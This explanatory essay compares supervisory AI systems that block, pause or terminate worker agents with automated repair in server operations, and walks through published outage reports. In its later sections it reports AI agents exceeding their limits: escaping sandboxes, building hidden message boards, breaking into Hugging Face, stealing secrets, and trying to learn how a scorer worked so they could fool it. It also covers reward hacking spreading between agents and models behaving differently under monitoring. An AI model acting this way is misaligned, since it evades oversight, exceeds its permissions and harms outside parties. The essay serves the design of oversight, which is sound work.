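# When supervisory AI agents should be allowed to terminate or restrict other agents

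## What it means for one AI agent to stop another

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as by running code, sending messages or changing files, sometimes for hours with nobody watching each step. Agents make mistakes, and occasionally one goes well beyond what its user allowed. Companies therefore run a second AI system that can block an agent's action, pause its run or end it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a typical arrangement in which one frontier agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which that agent plans them. There is much less agreement about when the second system should act by itself, because its evidence is often uncertain and both intervening and failing to intervene can do damage.

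In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a case of one AI system stopping another in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. During a long session inside the company, a Claude agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods. (A pod is the smallest unit that cluster-management software starts and stops, usually one program or a few running together.) The agent also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs still running on hundreds of GPUs. A second model, which checks such commands before they run, flagged them in time and held them back. The agent then either found a safer way or checked with the user before going on. The second model was right to stop the agent, since the commands would have wrongly ended a great deal of work, and it did not have to terminate anything to do so.

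The same mistake also happens on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

### Workers, supervisors and stops

A worker is an AI agent that uses tools to carry out a task. A supervisor watches workers and can act against them. It is either an AI agent or a classifier, which is a model that sorts its inputs into categories, here "allow" and "block".

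In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the supervisor is a classifier that reviews the worker's actions before they run. The worker can read files, and edit those inside the project directory, without review. A quick yes-or-no filter checks shell commands and most other actions, and a slower pass reasons about any that the filter flags before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the worker's commands, but Anthropic removes the worker's explanations so that the worker cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. One default rule covers shared resources and jobs that the worker did not create.

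OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a similar arrangement called Auto-review. The worker operates inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits which files and networks it can reach, and a separate agent reviews each request to go outside. OpenAI's documentation describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the same requests need approval and only the approver has changed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the worker should not review itself. OpenAI trains the worker to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat the approval requirement as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run.

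Anthropic lists four reasons a worker may need stopping: it can be overeager and take initiative the user would not approve; it can honestly misjudge how far an action reaches; hostile instructions planted in a file or web page can hijack it; or it can pursue a goal of its own. When Anthropic wrote this, it was not seeing the last of these in practice. The defense in every case is to block the action, so "misbehavior" covers honest error as well as disobedience. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) takes a similarly broad view of monitoring, which should detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies, and then trigger either an automated safeguard or human review.

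A stop is any action by a supervisor that keeps a worker from going on as it was. There are four main forms:

- A refused action: the supervisor blocks one command and the worker carries on. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its refusals.
- Reduced permissions: the worker keeps running but may do less by itself. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.
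- A pause: the worker halts with its state intact, so that it can resume. The monitor that OpenAI describes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) can halt a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
- Termination: the run ends for good. Claude Code terminates the process at the same limit of blocks when it is running without an interface through which to ask a person.

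The first two are restrictions, since the worker continues under tighter limits. A mistaken restriction is much less disruptive than a mistaken termination. Anthropic says of its own classifier that a wrong refusal leads to one retry, whereas killing the session at every false alarm would make long tasks very hard to finish.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false stop occurs when a supervisor stops a worker that was doing nothing wrong. A missed stop occurs when a worker misbehaves and the supervisor acts too late or not at all.

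After pausing internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI built a new monitor and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. In one replay, the model had many stuck processes and every command hung. It then issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that pod. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards failed to stop the command, but it timed out before taking effect, and the company rated the incident as low in severity. The case closely resembles Anthropic's, except that OpenAI's command reached a single pod and Anthropic's reached about two thousand. A supervisor that treated the two commands alike would be either too strict with OpenAI's or far too lax with Anthropic's.

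A supervisor that interrupts less legitimate work usually misses more real misbehavior, because harmless workers show some of the same signs as misbehaving ones. A command that deletes old branches of a code repository looks the same whether the user asked for exactly that or only said something vague about cleaning up. In Anthropic's own measurements, adding the slower second pass cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5 to 0.4 percent but raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6 to 17 percent. The share let through was measured on only 52 real cases.

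Better information, where it exists, can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving the threshold cannot do. Claude Code now gives its classifier the state of the repository before any command that could discard uncommitted work, so the classifier can distinguish a harmless reset from one that would destroy that work.

Four numbers describe how well a supervisor performs. Suppose it watches 1,000 runs, of which 20 involve misbehavior, with these results:

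| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving runs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that are harmful (20 of 1,000, or 2 percent). The miss rate, often called the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful runs that the supervisor lets through (2 of 20, or 10 percent). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags (49 of 980, or 5 percent). Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The supervisor raises 67 flags and 18 are correct, so precision is about 27 percent.

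That last figure surprises people because a supervisor that catches 90 percent of misbehavior and wrongly flags only 5 percent of harmless runs sounds reliable. Yet if every flag led to a termination, the supervisor would end 49 harmless runs and only 18 bad ones. The problem gets worse when misbehavior is rarer. With 20 bad runs in 10,000 and the same error rates, the supervisor would flag 18 bad runs and 499 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to about 3.5 percent. Anyone writing rules for stops therefore needs the base rate of misbehavior as well as the supervisor's test scores. These rates can be measured for single actions or whole runs, but the results differ because a run of several hundred harmless actions offers several hundred chances for a false alarm.

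### The precedent from server operations

Engineers who run large computer services have dealt with this problem for more than twenty years. Their discipline, keeping such services running, is called site reliability engineering (SRE). Engineers at Google coined the term in 2003, according to TechTarget's *Google SREs test the limits of infrastructure automation*, and Google credits it to Ben Treynor Sloss, its vice president for round-the-clock operations.

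As their systems grew, operators of large computer systems turned to automatic stops. *Lessons learned from two decades of Site Reliability Engineering* reports that Google's computing power grew more than a thousandfold in twenty years, and that the company now spends far less effort on each server. Software does much of the remaining work. A health check automatically tests whether a server works, and a failed check can take the server out of use. Automated remediation is software that restarts, replaces or removes components it judges faulty, without human approval. AWS's *About the health checks for your Auto Scaling group* explains that Auto Scaling, a service on Amazon's cloud, replaces a server whose status checks fail, after waiting a few minutes in case the fault clears. At Google, thousands of machines a day go into repair or leave service with no effort from its reliability engineers.

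The reason for not asking a person first was speed. Google's chapter on the history of its automation says it makes no sense to have someone press a button labeled "Allow system to continue to run." When the main copy of an advertising database had to move to another machine, the manual procedure took 30 to 90 minutes. The switch had to take less than 30 seconds, which was too fast for any procedure that depended on a person. So the team wrote a program, Decider, that completed the switch within 30 seconds 95 percent of the time.

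These programs act on ambiguous signals, so their record is relevant to AI supervisors. A watchdog, for example, is a small program that wakes up at intervals to check whether a server has done any work since the last check. If it hasn't, the watchdog assumes the server is stuck and kills it. But Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* points out that missing test requests can mean that the server, the system sending the requests, or the network between them has failed. In the last two cases, the watchdog kills a healthy server. Google accepts that automatic procedures sometimes make a bad situation worse, so it confines each one to a well-defined domain. Operators have had two decades to learn how much harm false stops do and which limits contain them.

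### Where the comparison is weak

Operators can tolerate many false stops because one server is much like another. AWS's *REL11-BP03 Automate healing on all layers* (2023) recommends responding to a hardware fault, an operating system bug or a memory leak in the same way, by terminating the server, letting an automatic replacement take over and analyzing the cause later. Operators can recover from even a very large error if they have copies of the data. Google once set up a storage cluster that deliberately left the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, an automatic program treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data and wiped the cluster's several petabytes at once, but Google had other live copies.

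A worker often has no such copy. OpenAI's long-running models can work for hours, days or even weeks, and terminating one may lose reasoning and unfinished changes that a new worker cannot easily continue from. AWS's advice to terminate first and investigate afterwards would be poor in that case unless something had saved the worker's progress.

In SRE terms, a worker agent in the middle of a task is more like a database master, the main copy of a database, than an ordinary server. When Google moved its advertising databases onto Borg, the system that assigns programs to machines, Borg relocated each program as often as once or twice a week. The team could tolerate this for the replicas but not for the masters. Besides writing Decider, its failover program, the team had to change every application that used the databases to cope with interruptions. Similarly, someone has to design an agent's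 work to survive a stop before anyone lets a supervisor stop it freely.

A server with a failing disk does not look for a way around the health check, but some AI workers do something similar. OpenAI found that its earlier models gave up when they met a sandbox restriction, while its long-running model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues stop a worker automatically after repeated refusals, partly to make the reviewer harder to game. Models also sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest tests, so a clean record under observation is weaker evidence about a worker than about a disk.

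Workers are also influenced by what they read, which can include each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments in which agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, under instructions not to write code to pass it. Working alone, 7 percent of agents broke the rule. In teams of 4 or 16, 33 percent broke it in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. A further experiment traced the gap to one sentence, found only in the teams' instructions, telling agents that a solution counts as accepted once it passes the tests they can see. In later rounds, each agent could also open a file of its teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected, so cheating could spread from one worker to another. Server failures can spread too, mostly by shifting load onto the remaining machines. But replacing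 a server with a bad disk removes the fault, whereas terminating a worker leaves the misleading sentence in the instructions, and any accepted cheat in the shared file, where other workers can read them.

The server record is therefore a good guide to the effects of mistaken and excessive stops, but a poor one to how often an AI supervisor will be right about a worker that adapts to it. It also doesn't show how much weight a person's approval deserves. A supervisor that asks a person whenever it is unsure can generate many requests, even though asking seems the safe course. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user under manual approval, and the reviewer refused only 7 of them. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for routine commands, though Anthropic suspects that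 many users click through by reflex. It also finds that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. People seem to scrutinize a few large decisions much more closely than a stream of small ones. A rule that sends every doubtful case to a person uses up that scrutiny, and the worker either waits or carries on while the person decides. So the rules have to specify what must be true before a supervisor may act without first asking a person.

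## What false stops have cost in server operations

Some operators of large computer services have published accounts of what happened when their rules let software act alone on a wrong reading of the evidence. They are unusually frank, and several give times to the minute. A reader can trace a false stop from the failed test, through the automatic action, to whatever ended the damage.

### Amazon, October 2025

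Amazon's outage of October 19 and 20, 2025 began with a software defect, not a false stop. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the start to 11:48 PM Pacific time, when a defect in the software that manages Amazon's addresses left DynamoDB, a database many other Amazon services depend on, without an address in the Northern Virginia region. Engineers had restored the address by 2:25 AM, and the false stops came hours later, during the recovery.

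EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers (called instances), could not launch new ones while the database was unreachable. Launches began to succeed again only at about 5:28 AM. Each new instance needed network settings before it could communicate, and the system that sends those settings had a large backlog. From 6:21 AM it was delivering them late, so instances started normally but could not yet reach the network.

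The late settings caused false failures in the health checks of Amazon's Network Load Balancer, which spreads incoming traffic over many servers. A separate system tests every node and takes any that fail out of service. This system was bringing new instances into service before their settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the node and the servers behind it were healthy. The system treated any node that failed a check as bad, so it removed the node from DNS, the directory that tells other computers where to send traffic, and put it back when the next check succeeded. Operators call this repeated removal and return "flapping".

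Flapping put extra load on the health-check system, which slowed down. The delayed checks triggered a more drastic response, an automatic failover that steers traffic away from a whole availability zone. (A zone is a group of data centers. Each region has several, so that one can fail without the others.) The failover took capacity out of service for load balancers that spanned more than one zone. Applications had connection errors if the remaining capacity could not carry their traffic.

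AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. Two hours and 44 minutes later, at 9:36 AM, engineers turned off automatic failover, which returned all the healthy nodes to service and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 PM, shortly after EC2 recovered.

Some of the damage lasted longer because the software terminated machines that it could not replace. Starting at 7:04 AM, failed health checks triggered the termination of instances used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. EC2 launches, which would normally have supplied replacements within minutes, were still impaired, so some of Lambda's internal systems ran short of machines. Engineers held back work that could wait to keep capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer, and Lambda had enough machines again by 11:27 AM. Some people calling through Amazon's call-center service, which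 relies on both Lambda and the load balancers, heard busy tones or silence.

Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, had a similar problem. Its automation replaces the machines under a customer's cluster when their credentials expire without renewal. That morning it began replacements that EC2 could not complete, and the affected clusters got stuck in a "modifying" state and could not process queries. Engineers stepped in at 6:45 AM to keep the backlog from growing. They restored the last of these clusters at 4:05 AM on October 21, almost 14 hours after AWS says the event ended.

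AWS is adding a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a zone failover. The checks may still be wrong, but the control will limit the capacity lost as a result.

### Azure, February 2012

Amazon's load balancer nodes were at least as healthy after each removal as before. During the leap-day outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud, automatic repair spread the fault to working machines.

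Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012) explains that Azure groups its servers into clusters of about 1,000, each with its own controller. When the controller classes a server as faulty, it restarts that server's virtual machines on healthy servers, which Microsoft calls service healing. Each virtual machine runs a small program, the guest agent, that stays in contact with a host agent on the physical server. When the guest agent first starts, it creates a security certificate that lasts one year. On February 29, 2012, it calculated the expiry date by adding one to the year, which gave February 29, 2013. That date does not exist, so the guest agent failed to create the certificate and shut down.

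When the host agent had heard nothing from the guest agent for 25 minutes, it reset the virtual machine and tried again. After three timeouts in a row on a virtual machine that had not yet run any customer code, it reported that the server's hardware was broken. The rule was reasonable because a software fault would normally have made the guest agent report an error, but this fault had disabled the guest agent. The controller then set the server aside for a person to investigate and moved its virtual machines to other servers. There each of them needed a new certificate, hit the same bug, and could cause the controller to take another healthy server out of service, in a cascade where each repair causes further failures.

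Microsoft had foreseen cascades, though not this one. Once the number of servers awaiting investigation in a cluster passed a threshold, the controller halted all healing and software updates there and left the cluster for its operators to handle. Many clusters were in the middle of an update that created new virtual machines, so the bug affected them as soon as the date changed, at 4:00 PM Pacific time on February 28. They reached the threshold at 5:15 PM, exactly three timeouts later. Most applications with more than one virtual machine stayed available, but with less capacity. Developers found the bug at 6:38 PM. Seventeen minutes later, Microsoft stopped customers from deploying or changing applications in every cluster worldwide, which it had never done before.

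The worst damage in seven of the clusters came after people had taken over. These clusters had only just begun the update, and the team decided to return them to older software with the bug fixed. Azure normally updates a cluster gradually over many hours, but the engineers updated every server at once, at 2:47 AM, because they were confident in their tests. Their package combined the older host agent with a networking component written for the newer one, and their test on a single server had not covered network connections. Every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its network connection, including those that had been healthy. Applications elsewhere depended on two of the services that went down. The clusters were largely working again by 8:00 AM, but Microsoft could not report all services healthy until 2:15 AM on March 1.

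The threshold worked as intended, but the handover to people went badly. A rule that halts automatic stops and calls an engineer gains time, but the engineer's response can be as sweeping as the software's. In this case, the response skipped the gradual rollout that would have exposed the mistake on a few servers.

### GitHub, 2012 and 2018

GitHub, which stores and manages code for software developers, has had three well-documented incidents in which software reassigned or shut down working machines.

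In September 2012, a change to the structure of GitHub's main database created more load than the operations team had seen during such changes before, and the database failed its health checks (GitHub, 2012). Cluster software then moved the main role to a second server and stopped the database on the first. The second server did not yet have the frequently used data in memory, so it was slow and failed the same checks, and the software moved the role back to the first. An engineer then switched off all health checks and automatic failover, and the site slowly recovered.

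Switching the automation off also suspended a needed action that would have told one server to copy its data from the new main database, so that server fell out of date. When the engineer tried to turn the automation back on the next morning, the cluster software crashed and the three servers split into two groups that no longer cooperated. At 8:19 AM the out-of-date server became the main database. The team powered it off at 8:26 AM, which took the whole site down. During those seven minutes, the mismatch between databases made 16 private repositories accessible to people without permission.

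Over the two days, GitHub was down for one hour and 46 minutes and performed poorly for another hour. GitHub wrote that if anyone on its operations team had been asked whether to fail over, the answer would have been "a resounding no." It changed the configuration so that only a member of the team could move the main database role.

GitHub's file servers still failed over automatically, and three months later they shut each other down. They worked in pairs, one active and one on standby (*Downtime last Saturday*, 2012). If both wrote to the same data, they could corrupt it beyond recovery, so the standby cut its partner's power before taking over. This method is called STONITH, for "Shoot The Other Node In The Head."

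On December 22, a network vendor ended a process on one of GitHub's switches while gathering diagnostic data. The partner switch stopped receiving that process's regular signals while the link between the two was still up. It was built to treat this combination as a malfunction, so it took over by a method that blocked traffic between many switches for about a minute and a half. Many file servers received no signals from their partners for longer than their timeouts allowed, and sent commands to shut those partners down. Some of the commands never arrived. When the network came back, each server in a number of pairs treated itself as the active one and terminated the other.

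A server that loses contact with its partner can't tell whether the partner or the network has failed. STONITH was meant to protect the data, and it seems to have done so, but it left both servers in the affected pairs down. Before restarting a pair, staff had to find out which server had been active, because only that one was sure to have the latest files. The central logs usually showed this. When they didn't, someone had to start one server without its file service and read its local logs. The work took more than five hours. GitHub decided to suspend automatic failover before every future change to its network switches, however small.

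By 2018 GitHub was again using automatic database failover, through a program called Orchestrator. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) reports that at 22:52 UTC, during routine replacement of optical equipment, its main East Coast data center lost contact with its East Coast network hub for 43 seconds. Copies of Orchestrator on the West Coast and in a public cloud could still reach one another. They formed a majority, which was all the rules required, so they began promoting West Coast databases to the main role. The link was working again before GitHub's monitoring raised its first alerts at 22:54.

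By then the team could not safely switch back to the East Coast, because its databases held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast, and the West Coast was taking in new changes that the East Coast lacked. Applications on the East Coast also had to send most of their database requests across the country, and they could not handle the delay. The team put protecting the data ahead of speed. It paused several services, restored terabytes from backups, and waited for dozens of database copies to catch up.

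Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, roughly 2,000 times as long as the break in the network. About 200,000 automatic notifications to other companies' systems expired and were lost. GitHub reported no loss of user data, but it still had to reconcile the uncopied changes, including 954 in one of its busiest database clusters. Orchestrator had acted as configured, but nobody had ensured that the applications could run on the database setup it was allowed to create. GitHub decided to stop it from promoting databases across regions.

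The 2018 case is the closest of these to stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task. Most of the harm came from the replacement starting new work without the last few seconds of the old work. A supervisor that terminates a coding agent and starts another from an earlier copy of the files can likewise create two versions, each missing changes made in the other.

### Why repair makes failures grow

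In *Failure Recovery*, Guo, McDirmid and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, examined major outages at several companies, including Azure's, and concluded that repair mechanisms often amplify and prolong failures. Citing the medical rule "first, do no harm," they argue that it may be better to do nothing about an existing failure than to risk a catastrophe. They would keep automatic repair but have the software assess the condition of the whole system before it acts on one part.

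A diagram of the December 2010 outage at Skype, the internet calling service, shows how protective shutdowns can spread a failure. A bug crashed about a fifth of all Skype clients, and 25 to 30 percent of the "supernodes," which were users' computers that also served as directories for everyone else. When the crashed clients restarted, they searched for a directory, which put more load on the remaining supernodes. Overloaded supernodes then shut down to protect the computers they ran on, which disconnected more clients and increased the load on the supernodes still running.

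Each arrow in the diagram has a plus sign if a rise in the first quantity raises the second, and a minus sign if it lowers the second. A loop with an odd number of minus signs counteracts a change, while a loop with an even number, including zero, amplifies it. The Skype loop has two minus signs, because more supernodes mean fewer disconnected clients and more load on each supernode means fewer supernodes. Amazon's flapping loop had none, because removals raised the load on the checker, the added load delayed more checks, and the delayed checks caused more removals. Someone drafting a rule for automatic stops can apply this test on paper by asking whether a stop makes its own trigger more likely to recur.

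Guo and colleagues describe the leap-day bug as spreading from server to server without end. But according to Microsoft's report, which is more detailed on this point, the threshold stopped the healing after 75 minutes in the clusters that the bug hit first. That makes this the clearest case in the published reports of a built-in limit halting a cascade.

### Causes that recur

In several of these incidents the faulty component was the checker. Amazon's checker marked healthy nodes as failed. GitHub's *Recent Load Balancer Problems* describes an earlier case, in which heavy load made heartbeat checks time out repeatedly while the services they were checking worked correctly. During Amazon's 2025 outage, the website where customers ask for support locked out legitimate customers until 2:40 AM because a system that holds account data gave it wrong responses. Amazon had designed the site to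 skip that system if it failed to respond, but had no defense against a wrong response. An AI supervisor can also fail to respond or give a wrong result, so it needs checks of its own.

A shared cause can also look like many separate faults. The Azure controller marked one server after another as faulty because of a bug they all had, and each of GitHub's file servers treated a network problem as a failure of its partner. Guo and colleagues describe another case, the Amazon outage of April 2011. After a network failure, storage nodes lost contact with their copies, treated them as lost, and all requested space for new ones at once. The old copies still existed and had to keep their space until the new ones were ready, so the storage ran out.

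The number of simultaneous alarms is evidence about their cause. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine failures in large training jobs are typically independent, and that several machines very rarely fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 servers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking each hour, independently of the others. An average of one server would fail each hour, and the chance of 20 or more failing in the same hour would be less than one in a billion billion. If 20 servers fail their checks within an hour, the failures almost certainly have a shared cause, such as the network, an update or a faulty checker, and replacing the servers one by one will not help.

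A burst of flags among AI workers is just as strong a sign of a shared cause as it is among servers, but the flags may be correct. Many agents may run on the same model and instructions, and one misleading sentence in those instructions can make a large share of them actually misbehave, as it did in the experiments on cheating. Someone should look for the common factor before the supervisor terminates all the agents or dismisses the flags.

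Removal without a replacement caused much of the harm at Lambda and Redshift, and it can take down a service even when the original problem is small. Google's Gmail failed in September 2009 after staff took a few servers offline for routine maintenance, according to Guo and colleagues. A recent upgrade had increased the load by more than Google estimated, and some request routers became overloaded. The recovery mechanism redirected their traffic to the other routers, which then became overloaded too. Within minutes no routers were left, and the outage lasted until Google added capacity. Each redirection made sense for the overloaded router, but the mechanism did not check whether the remaining routers could carry the traffic.

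The last recurring cause is stale information. On August 11, 2016, staff at the online forum Reddit were moving the data on which of its servers were healthy. They had switched off the autoscaler, a program that uses those data to add and remove servers. *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, which draws on the account of Reddit's infrastructure lead, says that another management program detected the manual change and reversed it. The autoscaler turned back on, read the half-moved data, and terminated many of the site's application and caching servers in 16 seconds. Reddit was down for more than an hour, according to The Register (2016), and took about three hours to return to normal because the caches were empty.

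Stale information also started Amazon's 2025 outage. Several copies of a program were applying address plans for the DynamoDB database. Each copy checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One copy was unusually delayed, and while it was still working, another applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The cleanup then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database. AWS says the system could not repair itself and a person had to correct it.

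In the DynamoDB failure, the program's check was correct when it was made but out of date by the time of the write. A supervisor's judgment of an AI worker can go out of date in the same way. By the time a termination takes effect, the worker may have finished the suspicious step, asked the user and received permission, or handed the task to another agent. Checking again immediately before an irreversible stop takes little effort, and it would have prevented the DynamoDB failure if nothing could change between the check and the write.

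### The repairs that get no report

All of these cases come from outages serious enough for someone to explain in public. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has "broad and significant customer impact," and its page lists 18 of them from April 2011 to October 2025. Companies don't publish such reports when software correctly takes a broken server out of use, as Google's does every day. A reader who knew only the outage reports would therefore badly overestimate how often automatic repair goes wrong.

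*Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) examines 189 incidents in which automation played a part, taken from the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public reports on software incidents that Nash runs. People had to intervene to resolve 75 percent of them, which is a good reason to keep staff who understand the system and can take over from it. The same selection limits this figure. An automatic repair that works prevents the incident and never enters the collection, so the figure doesn't measure how often automation fails.

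Some operators have published data on routine operation. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports on the software that repairs Facebook's network equipment. In the month starting April 1, 2018, the software fixed 99.7 percent of failures in the switches that connect racks of servers, 99.5 percent in the layer above them, and 75 percent in the core devices that link whole data centers, many of which ran other companies' incompatible software.

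These percentages are a little generous. Half of the repairs turned a port off and on again, and almost a third restarted a configuration service. But 8.5 percent only collected details about a broken fan or an unresponsive device and passed the problem to a technician. The figures also don't show how many of the repairs were necessary. A port that had only appeared to fail would presumably count as fixed once it responded again.

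*Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring everyday mistakes. It covers 20,218 cases from one month in Microsoft's cloud in which a server stopped responding to its controller. The existing rules either rebooted the server or moved its virtual machines elsewhere. A statistical model estimated that the other choice would have meant less downtime in about a third of the cases. In about a quarter of all cases, the rules had moved the virtual machines when a reboot would have been quicker. These are estimates, not observed outcomes, but a trial in production supports the general point, since servers under the new policy had 53 percent less downtime on average than servers under the old rules. For years, the old rules had often chosen the worse of two repairs, which caused some avoidable downtime but no public disaster.

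ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, deliberately stops healthy machines along with faulty ones. Wan and colleagues describe training jobs on 9,600 GPUs in which one faulty machine can leave all the others waiting. Finding the exact machine may take hours, so when a job hangs without an error message, the software compares what the machines are doing and evicts the whole group that differs from the rest. Usually one or two of the group's eight machines are faulty, and the other six or seven are healthy.

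The company accepts this because it has limited the harm a mistaken eviction can do. The evicted group is less than 1 percent of the job, and prepared spare machines are ready to take over. The system saves the training state at every step and keeps backup copies outside any group it might evict together. In two large jobs, automatic eviction and restart resolved 73.1 and 56.8 percent of all incidents, counting only failures with a clear error signal. Evictions of whole groups resolved another 24 incidents without human intervention. In one hang, the software evicted six machines and restarted the training on spares. Several days of background testing then showed that two of the six had been defective.

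## What it has cost to stop misbehaving AI agents too late

ByteDance evicts healthy machines because it would cost more to leave thousands of others idle while it looks for the faulty one. Waiting can do even more damage when the faulty component is an AI agent that keeps acting. The best-documented example is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had several chances to stop them before the break-in.

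### OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

OpenAI intended these agents to work alone. It trained and tested them in sandboxes, many without internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared package service on the company's network. At 17:06 UTC on May 12, an agent in a training run left a note in that service asking other agents to upload a file it needed, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own. The first note did no damage, and terminating the agent over it would have been hard to justify. But it was evidence that the barriers between agents did not work, a problem for every run that used the service.

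By May 26, agents had also bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. The activity continued through June, and on June 26 agents gained administrator access to the package service.

A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and recognized that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. This was two weeks before the break-in, and it was probably the best of the missed chances to stop the agents. The alert was correct, staff had investigated it, and ending the test would have meant little more than having to run it again. The decision was harder at the time than it looks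 now, because OpenAI had asked these agents to attack software and some alarming activity was normal. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless.

Heavy use by the agents crashed the package service on July 4. Responders opened a security incident on July 5 and found an unauthorized account, among other signs of a takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt copy running the next day. This was a restriction, since it removed one means of access and let the tests resume on July 7. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or understand why the messages between agents mattered. Other employees had seen the board in late May and again on June 27.

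Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8 and had a new message board later that day. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of this activity while the first board existed. The company's later review found that serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had become more common over one of the training runs that produced the model, and rebuilding the package service could not remove behavior the model had already learned.

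On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, agents extracted the first confidential data from a Hugging Face server. That afternoon they began running their own commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one program to having administrator-level access across several clusters. By July 13, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

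METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

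OpenAI did not end the intrusion. A large share of the runs, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, ended around the start of July 12 for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

METR's counts are approximate because its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. METR also did not examine how OpenAI had responded to the warnings, so that part of the history relies on OpenAI's own account.

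OpenAI found out more than a week after the break-in began. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets from a company store, taken control of a host machine and created an administrator account.

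Some of the agents active that day ran on a different model and had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind, so ending the earlier runs had not removed the danger. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down, but OpenAI then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29.

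### What the delay cost

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In early July, OpenAI was already using this monitoring on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI tuned the monitors for its investigation to behavior it already knew about, and the deployed version may have benefited from this. Paging someone also doesn't by itself stop an agent, as the alert of June 27 had shown. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even so, a day's warning would have mattered. If OpenAI counts the breach from the first data taken from a Hugging Face server, at 04:38 on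 July 11, the page would have come before an agent shared the stolen credentials at 09:41 on July 10.

The costs to OpenAI were large, but nobody has published a total. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used in OpenAI's investigation alone. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company described "significant cost and delays" to its research. The new safeguards add about 20 percent on average to the computing needed for parts of its training.

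Not all of this was due to the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." It had also found that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause in that case.

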